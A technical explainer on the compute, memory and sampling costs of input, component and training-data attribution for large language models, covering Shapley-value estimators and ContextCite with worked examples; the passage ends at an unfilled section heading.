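# The computational cost of perturbation, Shapley and gradient-based attribution on large foundation models

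## What attribution asks and what one measurement costs

Attribution methods in machine learning score the factors behind a model's output to show how much each one mattered. The models here are foundation models, large neural networks that a developer trains once on broad data and other people then use for many purposes. Most are language models, which read text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute a probability for every token that could come next. They do this using parameters, which are numbers set during training, and a large model has billions of them.

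Suppose someone gives such a model a long tenancy agreement, asks who pays for repairs, and gets the answer "the tenant". Input attribution means looking for the parts of the prompt that produced that answer, such as particular sentences of the agreement. Component attribution means looking for the parts of the network that produced it, such as single neurons or attention heads (which move information between tokens). Training-data attribution means looking for the documents that led the model to read the clause as it did. Input attribution developed in explainable AI, component attribution in mechanistic interpretability, and training-data attribution in data-centric AI, and people in one field have mostly not used the terms of the others.

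The obvious procedure is the same in all of them. Take the item away, measure the output again, and score the item by the difference. This is removal, or ablation. To write it down, let v(S) be the number that comes out when only the items in the set S are present; v is the value function. If A is the full set, the effect of removing item i is

v(A) − v(A without i).

For the tenancy agreement, v could be the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to "the tenant" when some of the sentences are deleted. Attention heads are harder to delete, so researchers set a head's activation (the numbers it computes) to zero, or to the value it takes on a contrasting prompt (activation patching). For training data, v(S) is the output of a model trained on S alone. The difference is then the leave-one-out effect, and measuring it requires retraining the model.

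Before measuring anything, the analyst has to choose which quantity to explain and which units to score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of input-attribution methods, points out that the first choice arises because a language model returns a sequence and not a single number. The quantity could be the score of one token, the probability of a whole answer, or whether the answer is correct. The units can be anything from fragments of words to whole documents. Attribution to training data involves a similar choice, and *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes work that scores single tokens, single examples, groups of examples and entire domains. The choice of unit affects how much computation is needed, since a prompt with 40 sentences may well have 1,000 tokens.

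Removing items one at a time can also miss the effect of redundant items. If two sentences of the agreement state the same rule, deleting either one alone changes nothing, so both score zero. The Shapley value addresses this by averaging an item's marginal contribution over all orders in which the items could be added, which involves measuring many subsets.

### Shared techniques, shared cost problems

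Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in the position paper *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that attribution to inputs, training examples and model components relies on nearly the same techniques. They group the methods by technique. Perturbation methods remove or alter items and measure the output again, for example after covering parts of an image with grey squares, patching activations or retraining without an example. Gradient methods avoid these removals by computing how fast the output changes when a pixel, an activation or a parameter changes slightly. Linear approximations fit an additive formula to the results of many random removals and use its coefficients as scores. LIME does this for inputs, Datamodels for training examples and COAR for components.

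The parallels extend beyond the labels to the computations. Integrated Gradients, a method for inputs, adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. TracIn, a method for training data, adds up products of gradients along the path that the parameters took during training. The computational demands are therefore similar too. Perturbation methods require a lot of computation because the number of possible removals grows rapidly with the number of items, whatever the items are. Linear approximations need many model evaluations to fit well. Gradient methods need less computation, except where they combine many gradients or use second derivatives.

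Zhang and colleagues address the objection that the three fields have done well separately and have different rivals, such as other data selection methods for data attribution and model pruning for component attribution. They also concede that some methods fall outside their scheme, including sparse autoencoders, which learn new units of analysis from a model's activations. Neither point much weakens the argument about compute. A linear approximation has to get its data from removals, as Zhang and colleagues note for LIME, so someone counting chip-hours might even reduce the scheme to a choice between running the model many times and differentiating it.

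### Passes, gradients and second derivatives

A forward pass computes the model's output from its input, layer by layer. A gradient lists the rates at which one number, such as a loss or the log-probability of an answer, changes with each of many others. A backward pass computes gradients by applying the chain rule from the output back through the layers.

Nearly all the arithmetic in these passes is multiplication by matrices of parameters, and one matrix is enough to see what everything costs. Take a layer that computes y = Wx for one token. Each weight in W takes part in one multiplication and one addition, hence 2 operations per weight, and 2N per token for a model with N parameters. Now let δy stand for the slopes of the output with respect to y. The backward pass does two things with it:

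- δx = Wᵀδy, the slopes for the activations below, at another 2N per token over the whole model;
- dW = δy xᵀ, the slopes for the weights themselves, at 2N more.

The online book *How To Scale Your Model* derives these counts in its chapter *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, and they add up to 6N operations per training token. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) uses the same figure. Epoch AI checked the ratio of backward to forward work with a profiler and found it close to 2:1 for deep networks with large batches, though it warned that the profiler miscounts some operations. The ratio ranged from 1:1 to 3:1, with the upper end coming from weight updates after very small batches, which are not part of attribution on a finished model.

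The compute needed for attribution depends on which gradients the method uses. Scores for input tokens or components need only gradients with respect to activations, so a forward and backward pass takes 4N FLOPs per token. Scores for training examples also need weight gradients, which brings the total to 6N. Input-token and component scores take 6N too if the script leaves weight gradients switched on.

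The counts leave out the work of comparing tokens inside attention, which grows with the length of the text. *How To Scale Your Model* gives the ratio of this work to the rest as T/(8D), for a text of T tokens and a model of width D. At a width of 4,096, the ratio is 3% for 1,000 tokens and reaches 100% at about 33,000. For mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parameters, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) counts 6 operations per active parameter. The gradient still has an entry for every parameter, active or not.

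Backward passes also need extra memory, because the chain rule reuses the activations from the forward pass. The book's rough estimate is about 20 stored values per token, layer and unit of width, which comes to about 5 GB for a 1,000-token prompt in a model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096. A forward pass alone can discard almost all of these values as it goes.

Two further objects, the per-example gradient and the Hessian, arise only in attribution to training data. A per-example gradient is the gradient of the loss (the measure of how badly the model predicts a text) on a single training example, with one number per parameter. Ordinary training never produces it, because the multiplication that yields dW sums over all the examples in a batch. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, here of the training loss with respect to the parameters. Its N² entries describe how each slope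 changes as each parameter changes. Influence functions, which estimate leave-one-out effects without retraining, require its inverse.

No one forms that matrix for a large model. What one can compute is a Hessian-vector product, the Hessian H times some chosen vector v. If g(θ) is the gradient at parameters θ, then for a small step ε

Hv ≈ [g(θ + εv) − g(θ)] / ε,

so the product only describes how the gradient changes in one direction. Automatic differentiation, the software that carries out backward passes, gets it exactly, by differentiating the gradient computation once more. A benchmark on ICLR Blogposts, a site attached to a machine-learning conference, timed this on an image network (ResNet34), a vision transformer and the language model BERT. In the JAX framework a product took two to three times as long as a gradient. In PyTorch, on the two transformers, it took four to five times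 as long, which the post puts down, tentatively, to an interface that was still young. All of these models are tiny next to the ones discussed here, so the multiples are a guide and no more.

### A running example

As an illustration, the calculations from here on assume a model with 8 billion parameters, a prompt of 1,000 tokens in 40 sentences, and a training set of one million examples of 512 tokens each. They also assume a chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. A chip-hour is one such chip working for one hour.

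| Measurement | Operations | Time on one chip |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass on the prompt | 2 × 8×10⁹ × 1,000 = 1.6×10¹³ | 0.04 s |
| Forward and backward, activation gradients only | 3.2×10¹³ | 0.08 s |
| Forward and backward, with weight gradients | 4.8×10¹³ | 0.12 s |
| Gradient on one training example | 6 × 8×10⁹ × 512 ≈ 2.5×10¹³ | 0.06 s |
| One training pass over all the data | ≈ 2.5×10¹⁹ | 61,000 s, or 17 hours |

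The assumed chip speed is realistic. Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 380 to 430 trillion operations per second for each H100 chip while training its largest model. The Beam team reached 21% of the peak of a newer chip, the B300, or about 470 trillion. Better-tuned code can run much faster. Hu (2026), in *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, measured 18,812 tokens per second per GB200 chip on a Llama-type 8B model in ordinary 16-bit arithmetic. At that rate the training pass would take 7.6 hours. The measurement implies about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, 2.7 times the speed assumed here, and the two figures agree after allowing for the extra attention work that Hu's much longer sequences require. All these rates come from training runs with full batches, and an attribution script that processes one prompt at a time may be much slower.

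Removing each of the 40 sentences in turn takes 41 forward passes, or less than two seconds. Ablating model components takes longer because there are more of them. The 8B model in the Llama 3 report has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, so ablating all 1,024 heads one by one takes 41 seconds. It also has 14,336 feed-forward neurons per layer, about 459,000 in all, and ablating these one by one takes five hours per prompt. That is practical for a single case study but not for a survey of thousands of prompts.

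Under the unified view of attribution, deleting a sentence and deleting a training example are the same technique, but one measurement takes 0.04 seconds for the sentence and 17 hours for the training example, a ratio of about 1.5 million. The ratio would be even larger for a large model's full training run, because the 17 hours covers only half a billion tokens, which is closer to a fine-tuning set than to the trillions used to train a large model. Meta set a training budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations for its largest Llama 3 model. On the chip assumed here, repeating that run once without one document would take 26 million chip-hours.

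Gradient methods have this problem too, though it can be overstated. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes methods that sum gradients over many steps as computationally prohibitive for a trillion-parameter model. Fifty steps on a 1,000-token prompt, at 4N operations per token, take 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, or a little over eight chip-minutes. That seems quite manageable for one prompt, but 100,000 prompts would take nearly 14,000 chip-hours, and the paper's description begins to fit.

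Memory is the last constraint, and for training data it may be the tightest. In half precision each number takes two bytes, so one gradient of an 8B model takes 16 GB, as Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026) note in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*. A million gradients take 16 petabytes. Meta's storage system for Llama 3 held 240 petabytes on 7,500 servers and could sustain 2 terabytes per second, so the gradients would fit, but reading them back would occupy the entire system for more than two hours. One chip finishes a gradient every 0.06 seconds, producing 260 GB of output per second, so eight chips writing at once would saturate the system. Recomputing the gradients in 17 chip-hours takes fewer resources than storing them whole, which is why Heo and colleagues, among others, compress them before storing them. The full Hessian would need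 128 exabytes, more than 500 times what Meta's system could hold. An exact Hessian-vector product doesn't require storing the Hessian, but the training loss is an average over all the examples. Each product would therefore take two to three times as much work as computing all the gradients, or 34 to 51 chip-hours.

Five quantities therefore determine the computing resources an attribution job needs, and at the scale of the example, each of them makes at least one method infeasible.

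| Cost driver | In the running example | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Number of items | 40 sentences; 1,024 heads; 459,000 neurons, or 459 million counted separately at each token | Patching every neuron at every token, one at a time: 212 chip-days per prompt |
| Runs per item | One for a simple removal; for exact Shapley values, 2⁴⁰ subsets of sentences in all | Exact Shapley values: about 1,400 chip-years for one prompt |
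| Cost per run | 0.04 seconds for a changed prompt; 17 chip-hours for a changed training set | Leave-one-out retraining for every example: about 1,950 chip-years |
| Number of queries (outputs to explain) | 17 chip-hours each time a new query needs the training gradients again | Recomputing the gradients for each new query: 17,000 chip-hours for 1,000 queries |
| Memory | 16 GB per gradient; 16 petabytes for all of them; 128 exabytes for the Hessian | Storing full per-example gradients, and influence functions that form the Hessian explicitly |

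## Estimating Shapley values with a limited number of model runs

Removing one sentence at a time is quick, but it misses the importance of sentences that repeat each other. Suppose an agreement has three sentences. Sentence A makes the tenant responsible for repairs, sentence B repeats the rule in other words, and sentence C gives the date rent is due. Either A or B is enough for the answer "the tenant", so let v(S) be 1 if the set of sentences S contains A or B, and 0 otherwise. Deleting any one sentence leaves v at 1, so all three removal scores are 0, even though deleting both A and B would remove the answer.

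Each sentence's Shapley value is the average change in v when that sentence is added, across all six orders in which the sentences can be added to an empty prompt.

| Order of adding | Change from A | Change from B | Change from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

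Removals can also overstate a part's contribution. If the answer needed both A and B, deleting either one would destroy it, so each would score 1 even though the total effect is only 1. The Shapley values would again be 1/2 each. Mohammadi (2024) found this overstatement in real prompts in *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, which reports both measures. Mohammadi asked four open-weight language models to choose between two flights and divided the answer among the words of the question. Removing one price or travel time from the full question changed the answer by several times that item's Shapley value. The Shapley value also averages over prompts missing most of the other words, where a lone "$200" means little. Someone deciding whether to cut a sentence from a prompt probably wants the removal effect, while someone dividing up responsibility for the answer wants the Shapley value.

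### The formula and its exact cost

For n items, the Shapley value of item i is

φᵢ = (1/n) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / C(n−1, |S|),

where the sum runs over all subsets S of the other items, |S| is the size of S, and C(n−1, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. So the formula averages the item's marginal contribution within each subset size, and then over the n possible sizes. Averaging over orders gives the same result, because in a random order the number of items ahead of i is equally likely to be anything from 0 to n − 1.

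Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that this is the only rule satisfying four axioms, which Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, set out along with several equivalent forms of the formula:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to v(all) − v(none), the difference between having every item and having none.
- Symmetry: two items that add the same amount to every subset containing neither of them have the same score.
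- Dummy player: an item that never changes v has a score of 0.
- Linearity: if v is the sum of two value functions, each score is the sum of the two corresponding scores.

In the example, single removals violated the efficiency axiom because their scores added up to 0, not 1. People who only want a ranking may not care about the total, and dropping efficiency allows a wider family of scores, including the Banzhaf value, which weights all subsets equally. Linearity helps with computation because it lets an estimator split v into a part with easily computed Shapley values and a remainder.

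Each run of the model on a subset can be used in every item's score, but 40 sentences have 2⁴⁰ subsets. At 0.04 seconds per run, these take the 1,400 chip-years of the running example. The number of subsets doubles with every added item, so small problems take much less time. Ten items take 41 seconds, 15 take 22 minutes and 20 take about 12 hours. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) computes exact values for sets of four, six and eight retrieved documents, which requires at most 256 subsets per query. Mohammadi did the same for ten small edits to the flight question plus a price change, which have 2,048 combinations.

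An analyst could therefore merge the 40 sentences into ten clauses and get exact Shapley values in under a minute, but the values would be for clauses instead of sentences. When Mohammadi merged words into larger units, the share of credit assigned to prices and travel times rose. Credit for the words merged with a price was counted toward the price, and contributions of opposite sign within a unit cancelled.

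### What the hardness results rule out

A cleverer algorithm is unlikely to avoid the 2ⁿ runs for neural networks in general, because exact computation is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. In *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) examined whether the difficulty depends on how an absent feature is defined. In the baseline variant, absent features take one fixed value. In the interventional variant, they take random values drawn without regard to the remaining features, and v is the average output. The conditional variant draws values that fit the remaining features. Earlier hardness proofs had mostly concerned the conditional variant, but Marzouk and colleagues proved that the simpler baseline and interventional variants are also NP-hard for several kinds of neural network,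 meaning at least as hard as deciding whether a logical formula has any solution.

For some other models, the difficulty of computing Shapley values depends heavily on the definition used. The same paper gives polynomial-time algorithms for baseline and interventional values on linear models, decision trees and ensembles that sum their trees' outputs, but conditional values can be NP-hard to compute even for a single decision tree.

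These worst-case results describe what happens as the number of features grows. Enumerating 256 subsets is still feasible, and the results leave open whether a particular network can be easy in practice, as Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verified SHAP*. The results also don't rule out approximation with a bounded absolute error. Estimating a score to within, say, 10% of its true size is NP-hard, as Musco and Witter (2024) note in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*. Suppose item i adds 1 to v for exactly those subsets that solve some logical formula, and 0 otherwise. Its score is zero if the formula has no solution and positive if it has at least one. An estimate within 10% would have to be zero in the first case and positive in the second, so it would reveal whether a solution exists. An estimate with an absolute error of up to 0.05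 could be zero even if one subset in a trillion were a solution.

One way to get exact Shapley values with little compute is to design the network for that purpose. This relies on another formula for the Shapley value. Let the interaction I(S) be the part of the output that appears only when all the items in S are present. Each interaction is split equally among its members, and an item's Shapley value is the sum of its shares. In the three-sentence example, I(A) and I(B) are both 1, while I(A, B) is −1 because the output is the same with both sentences as with one. Sentence A therefore scores 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, as before.

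*HarsanyiNet* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2023) presents a network in which each neuron is active only if all the inputs it depends on are present, so each neuron represents one interaction. A single forward pass gives both the output and the exact Shapley values. An earlier design, ShapNet, limited interactions to about four inputs and took 2⁴ times the computation of an ordinary network. Neither design helps with computing Shapley values for an existing language model.

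Boetius and colleagues instead take an ordinary trained network and compute guaranteed upper and lower bounds on the Shapley values. Their method starts with all subsets in one group and splits it by whether the subsets contain a certain feature. For each group, it passes ranges of values through the network's layers to get limits on v that hold for every subset in the group. Weighted sums of these limits give the bounds on the Shapley values. The method keeps splitting the groups that contribute most to the uncertainty. Once a group's upper and lower limits meet, it needs no further splitting, however many subsets it holds.

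On a small classifier of handwritten digits, with each image divided into 64 patches, Verified SHAP found exact values in 34 seconds despite the 2⁶⁴ possible subsets, because v was constant over huge groups of them. On tabular data it found exact values for up to 2²⁵ subsets, in 316 seconds, and for one dataset with 60 features it bounded the scores to within 10% of the network's output in 13 seconds. But it found no tight bounds on three other datasets with fewer than 60 features, and on one dataset, changing the activation function from ReLU to tanh raised the time for exact values from 25 to 670 seconds. All these networks are tiny, and the limits have to stay tight through every layer, so a language model with billions of parameters seems well out of reach for now. Verified SHAP is more useful here for providing correct answers to check estimators against.

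### Sampling random orders

The simplest estimator applies the definition to a random sample of orders:

1. Shuffle the sentences.
2. Start from the prompt with no sentences and add them one at a time in the shuffled order, running the model after each addition.
3. Record how much v changed when each sentence came in.
4. Repeat for m shuffles and average the changes for each sentence.

Each shuffle takes about n runs and gives one marginal contribution for every sentence. The contributions within a shuffle add up to v(all) − v(none), so the estimates satisfy efficiency exactly, however few shuffles there are.

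The standard error of a score averaged over m orders is σ/√m, where σ is the standard deviation of that item's marginal contribution from one order to the next. In the three-sentence example, A contributes 0 or 1 with equal chance, so σ is 0.5, and a standard error of 0.05 requires (0.5/0.05)² = 100 orders. That takes 4,000 runs (160 seconds) for 40 sentences and 100,000 runs (67 minutes) for 1,000 separate tokens. Scoring the model's 1,024 attention heads takes about as long as scoring the tokens. If the script deletes the absent text instead of replacing it with filler, the prompts are half as long on average, and the times for sentences and tokens drop by about half.

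The same arithmetic applies to Data Shapley, which scores training examples, but each run requires retraining the model. Even with the training set divided into 40 groups, 4,000 retrainings of up to 17 hours each can take nearly eight chip-years. In-Run Data Shapley avoids this by computing its scores during a single training run.

Whether an error of 0.05 is acceptable depends on the size of the scores. If 40 sentences share a total effect of 1, the average score is only 0.025, and the largest of 40 random errors will typically be about 0.12. A hundred orders are enough to identify a sentence that accounts for half the effect, but not to rank the minor ones. Making the error ten times smaller takes 100 times as many runs, which for this prompt would mean 400,000 runs and over four hours. The minor sentences probably need fewer runs than this, since an item that rarely matters also tends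 to have a smaller σ.

Mohammadi's careful Shapley estimates required about 8.6 million model runs. The prompts were far shorter than 1,000 tokens, with 40 to 49 units that were mostly single words, and Mohammadi sampled 1,000 orders for each of 48 questions on four models. The findings probably justified the computation. For one model and one flight question, the two prices and two travel times received only 11.2% of the credit, and the most influential unit was the letter "B" in the instruction to answer A or B.

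### Fitting all the scores at once

In permutation sampling each run of the model affects only two scores, those of the item that has just come in and the item that comes next. KernelSHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, uses every run for every score. It looks for the numbers x₁, …, xₙ that best predict v as a plain sum over the items present, by minimising

Σ w(|S|) · [v(S) − v(none) − Σ xᵢ]²,  with w(s) = 1 / [C(n, s) · s · (n − s)].

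The outer sum runs over all subsets except the empty and the full one, and the inner sum runs over the items in S. The xᵢ must add up to v(all) − v(none). With these weights, the solution is exactly the Shapley values, even if the inner sum is a poor approximation of v(S).

The three-sentence example is small enough to check. All six subsets have the same weight, 1/6. By symmetry, A and B get the same number a, which leaves 1 − 2a for C. The squared errors add up to 2(1 − a)² + 2(1 − 2a)² + 2a², which is smallest at a = 1/2. The regression therefore returns 1/2, 1/2 and 0.

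The full regression still needs v for every subset, so in practice KernelSHAP samples subsets with probabilities proportional to w, runs the model on those and solves the smaller regression. For 40 sentences, it draws single sentences about ten times as often as sets of 20. Solving the regression for 10,000 subsets drawn from 1,000 tokens takes on the order of 10¹⁰ operations, less than a thousandth of one forward pass.

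Mayer and Wüthrich proved that KernelSHAP's error also shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of runs, so regression can improve only the constant multiplying this rate. They also derived a formula for estimating the size of the error from the same runs. In a toy problem with four items, the formula was already accurate at 256 draws.

Some studies use very few runs. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) measures how 100 adjectives in a prompt affect the answers of five language models, using 200 subsets for each of 285 questions. Follow-up experiments brought the total to about 1.4 million calls. With only two runs per adjective, the ranking for any single question would be very noisy, so the study averages out the noise over the 285 questions. The paper describes the budget as a compromise that suffices for adjectives with large effects.

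### Choosing better subsets

Paired sampling is the improvement that adds the least computation. The estimator runs the model on each sampled subset and its complement or, if it samples permutations, uses each order and its reverse. In the three-sentence example, A gets all the credit in the order A, B, C, and B gets it all in the reverse order, so averaging the two gives the exact answer. Mayer and Wüthrich proved that an order and its reverse always give the exact answer when items interact at most in pairs. Each item in a pair comes ahead of the other in one of the two orders, so their interaction is split equally. The estimate can be wrong when three items interact, because the two orders give half of the interaction to each of the first and last items and nothing to the middle one, when each should get a third.

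In Musco and Witter's tests, pairing reduced the squared error by a factor of roughly four or more. But Li, Yu and Low (2026) showed in *Adalina* that it can also increase the error for a family of unbiased estimators. For that family, pairing is sure to help if v never changes sign. A raw log-probability meets this condition because it is never positive. Log-odds can be positive for some subsets and negative for their complements, and then pairing may increase the error.

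Musco and Witter's Leverage SHAP improves on KernelSHAP by replacing its heuristic sampling probabilities with leverage scores, which measure how much each row of data matters to a regression. Finding these scores normally takes a lot of computation, and here there would be one for each of nearly 2ⁿ subsets. But Musco and Witter found that the score of a subset S is 1/C(n, |S|). Leverage SHAP can therefore pick a size from 1 to n − 1, each equally likely, and then pick a random subset of that size. It also uses pairing and avoids drawing the same subset twice.

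The simple formula made it possible to prove an error guarantee. With on the order of n log(n/δ) + n/(εδ) runs, the squared error of the regression is within a factor of 1 + ε of the best possible, with probability 1 − δ. The squared error of the scores is then at most εγ times their squared size, where γ measures how badly a plain sum describes v. γ is 0 for a model without interactions and 3 in the three-sentence example. The guarantee is therefore weakest for prompts whose parts are redundant or interdependent, which are the prompts that make Shapley values worth computing.

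With ten runs per item on eight tabular datasets, Leverage SHAP had about half the squared error of the optimised KernelSHAP in the standard SHAP library. On the hardest dataset, the mean squared relative errors were 0.118 for plain KernelSHAP, 0.023 for the optimised version and 0.014 for Leverage SHAP. The square roots of these figures give errors of about 34%, 15% and 12% of the size of the true scores. For 40 sentences, ten runs per item would take 16 seconds.

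### Subtracting a guess

An estimator can use every run for every score without a regression. It averages over random subsets S, giving v(S) a positive weight in the scores of the items inside S and a negative weight in the scores of the items outside it. With suitable weights this is unbiased, but the noise depends on the size of v itself. If v is a log-probability that stays near −20 and varies by one or two, the estimator adds and subtracts numbers around 20 to find effects smaller than 1.

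Linearity offers a way out. For any function f, the Shapley values of v are those of f plus those of v − f. If f is a good guess at v, and simple enough for its Shapley values to be easy to compute, then only the small remainder v − f needs random sampling. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, proceed as follows:

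1. Run the model on m random subsets and divide the results into ten parts.
2. Set one part aside and fit f to the other nine, using either a linear formula or a set of decision trees.
3. Compute the exact Shapley values of f.
4. Use the part set aside to estimate the Shapley values of v − f, and add them.
5. Do this for each of the ten parts and average the results.

The correction is unbiased because f does not depend on the runs used to correct it. If f is linear and no runs are set aside, the method reduces to Leverage SHAP, so KernelSHAP's descendants also implicitly subtract a guess. In *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed that most known estimators do the same, and that the main part of their squared error is the variance of a weighted version of v − f, divided by the number of runs. This approximation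 holds once there are somewhat more than n runs (n times a power of log n). Designing an estimator then means choosing f and how to draw the subsets, and their method, EASE, uses a first batch of runs to choose both.

Adalina, an algorithm by Li and colleagues, uses the simplest possible f, a constant. It subtracts the average of v over the runs so far, and the Shapley values of a constant are all zero. It draws subsets of size s with probability proportional to 1/√(s(n − s)), a compromise between KernelSHAP, which favors very small and very large subsets, and Leverage SHAP, which weights all sizes equally. It needs on the order of (n/ε²) log(1/δ) runs to bring the whole vector of scores within a distance ε of the true values with probability 1 − δ. It also stores only a few numbers per item. The saving over a table of n² numbers makes no practical difference for 1,000 tokens, but it would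 for a million training examples.

The paper gives the constants in its bound, so we can calculate how many runs it requires for 40 sentences. Suppose v is a probability, so it lies between 0 and 1, and we want the same precision as before, an error of 0.05 per score (a distance of about 0.32 over all 40), with 95% certainty. The bound then requires about 450,000 runs, or five hours, compared with 4,000 runs for the permutation estimate. Most of the gap arises because the bound covers the worst possible v, while the figure of 4,000 assumes a particular spread and errors of typical size. Bounds like this are good for comparing how methods scale, but I would not use them to set a budget.

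The bound also assumes that v stays within fixed limits as n grows. The log-probability of a long answer has no such limits. Li and colleagues discuss a constructed case where v grows in proportion to n and their way of drawing subsets does worse than leverage scores by a factor of √n. In their experiments, an unbiased version of KernelSHAP sometimes estimated Shapley values clearly better than Adalina did. This version of KernelSHAP subtracts an amount that rises with the size of the subset, which is a better guess than a constant if v tends to rise as more of the prompt is restored.

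The table lists these guarantees alongside errors that Witter and colleagues measured at 40 runs per item, averaged over eight tabular datasets. The measured errors are square roots of the mean squared relative error. In every row, δ is the probability of missing the target, but ε refers to a different kind of error in each guarantee.

| Estimator | Number of runs | What this achieves | Measured error |
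|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | n(σ/ε)² | Standard error ε for a score with spread σ | 3.8% |
| KernelSHAP | Order of (n log n / ε²) log(1/δ), for an unbiased version | All scores together within distance ε, if v is bounded | 3.0%, for the usual version |
| Leverage SHAP | Order of n log(n/δ) + n/(εδ) | Regression error within a factor 1 + ε of the best | 2.1% |
| Regression-adjusted, with trees | k²n/(εδ), for k parts | Squared error at most ε times the weighted misfit of f | 1.2% |
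| Adalina | Order of (n/ε²) log(1/δ) | All scores together within distance ε, if v is bounded | Not tested |

Forty runs per item would take 64 seconds for the 40 sentences and 27 minutes for 1,000 tokens. The tree-based method's squared error was 11 times lower than that of permutation sampling, which would need roughly 11 times as many runs to match it. Even 40 runs per token is a lot for long prompts, so other methods fit sparse surrogates, assuming that only a few parts of the text matter.

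This ranking may not carry over to language models. Witter and colleagues could get true Shapley values on datasets with 30 or more features only by explaining random forests, which gives an advantage to an estimator that approximates the model with decision trees. When Boetius and colleagues tested the estimators on small neural networks, using exact values from Verified SHAP, Leverage SHAP again beat KernelSHAP, but the tree-based method performed inconsistently across datasets. In Witter and colleagues' tests, the tree-based method also did worse than KernelSHAP when very few model runs were allowed, presumably because there were too few to fit the trees.

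The size of the errors may carry over even less well. On a dataset called Communities, Leverage SHAP had a mean squared error of 0.0139 in Musco and Witter's tests and 0.000065 in the later ones, which is more than 200 times smaller. The later tests used four times as many runs, but that accounts for a factor of only about four. Most of the rest presumably comes from differences between the models that the two papers explained. An analyst working with a language model therefore has to measure the error on the prompt at hand.

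### Recognising too few runs

The easiest check is to repeat the whole estimate with a different random seed and compare the rankings. Suppose two sentences have true scores of 0.10 and 0.06. At 100 orders, with a standard error of 0.05 for each score, the estimates rank the two sentences wrongly 29% of the time, and two seeds disagree about which ranks higher 41% of the time. At 400 orders the seeds disagree 22% of the time, and at 1,600 orders 2%. If the top few sentences keep their ranks across seeds while the rest change, the number of orders was large enough to rank only those top few.

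Permutation sampling gives a standard error without repeating the estimate with a second seed, because the marginal contributions from different orders are independent. Mohammadi also resampled the 1,000 orders with replacement to get an interval for summary figures such as the share of credit assigned to prices.

Estimates from different seeds can agree and still be wrong. If a sentence matters in only one order out of 1,000, two samples of 100 orders each will both miss such orders 82% of the time, and both will then give the sentence a score of zero.

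Noise in v also adds to the error. Many closed models do not return the probability of an answer, so the analyst has to estimate it by sampling replies and counting them. Estimating one probability to within 0.05 can take 100 replies, but a Shapley estimate needs only one reply per subset if v is the probability and not its logarithm. That reply, scored 1 or 0, is an unbiased estimate of v, and using it adds at most 0.5 to the variance of each marginal contribution. With σ = 0.5, the variance rises from 0.25 to at most 0.75, so 300 orders with sampled replies are at least as accurate as 100 orders with exact values of v.

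### What stands in for the missing text

More runs bring the estimate closer to the Shapley values of v, but v depends on how the script handles a missing sentence. The script could delete the sentence, replace it with a row of underscores, insert a sentence from another agreement, or have a language model write one that fits the surrounding text. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes this as often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based attribution. Interventional and conditional replacements agree only when the features are independent, and the sentences of a contract depend on each other.

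The choice of how to remove text also changes the total that the scores divide. Suppose the model answers "the tenant" with probability 0.9 when it has the whole agreement. If it gives that answer with probability 0.6 without the agreement, because most agreements it trained on had the same answer, the sentences' scores add up to 0.3. If a page of underscores replaces the agreement and the probability is 0.2, the scores add up to 0.7, even though both sets of scores can be exact.

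Mohammadi measured how much this matters for one model, Qwen 3.8 27B, on 16 flight questions. When underscores replaced the missing words, the median share of credit going to prices and travel times was 19.1%. Removing the words entirely, replacing them with random tokens, or measuring the answer on a different scale gave medians from 16.4% to 24.6%. The main conclusion held, since most of the credit still went to other words, but the highest figure is 1.5 times the lowest, and sampling more orders would not remove the difference. A practical test is to rerun the estimate with a second kind of replacement, which takes another 160 seconds for the 40 sentences.

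## Attributing an answer to a long prompt

Sampling 100 orders of 40 sentences takes 160 seconds, which is fine for one disputed answer but slow for a tool meant to show the source of every answer. Prompts often need far fewer runs, because a language model can score a finished answer in one pass and most answers depend on only a few sentences. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, use both facts in this procedure:

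1. Let the model answer from the full prompt, and keep that answer fixed.
2. Divide the context (the text the model answers from, here the tenancy agreement) into units such as sentences.
3. Draw random masks. Each mask is a list of units to keep, and in ContextCite every unit stays in with probability 1/2.
4. For each mask, run the model on the kept units, the question and the original answer, and record the answer's log-probability.
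5. Fit a simple formula, called a surrogate, that predicts the recorded values from the masks. Its coefficients are the scores.

Step 4 takes one forward pass because the model computes next-token probabilities at every position of its input. The answer is already in the input, so the script only has to add up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens. Generating a new answer would take one pass per token. To explain a single sentence of the answer, the script can reuse the same runs, adding up the log-probabilities for that sentence alone and fitting the surrogate again.

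In the running example, 32 masks take 1.3 seconds, or about 0.6 seconds if the script deletes the masked sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues estimate that 32 masks take 32 times as much compute as generating the answer. This estimate is probably too high for a long prompt and a short answer, because their masks remove half of the text.

### Cached computation and the choice of units

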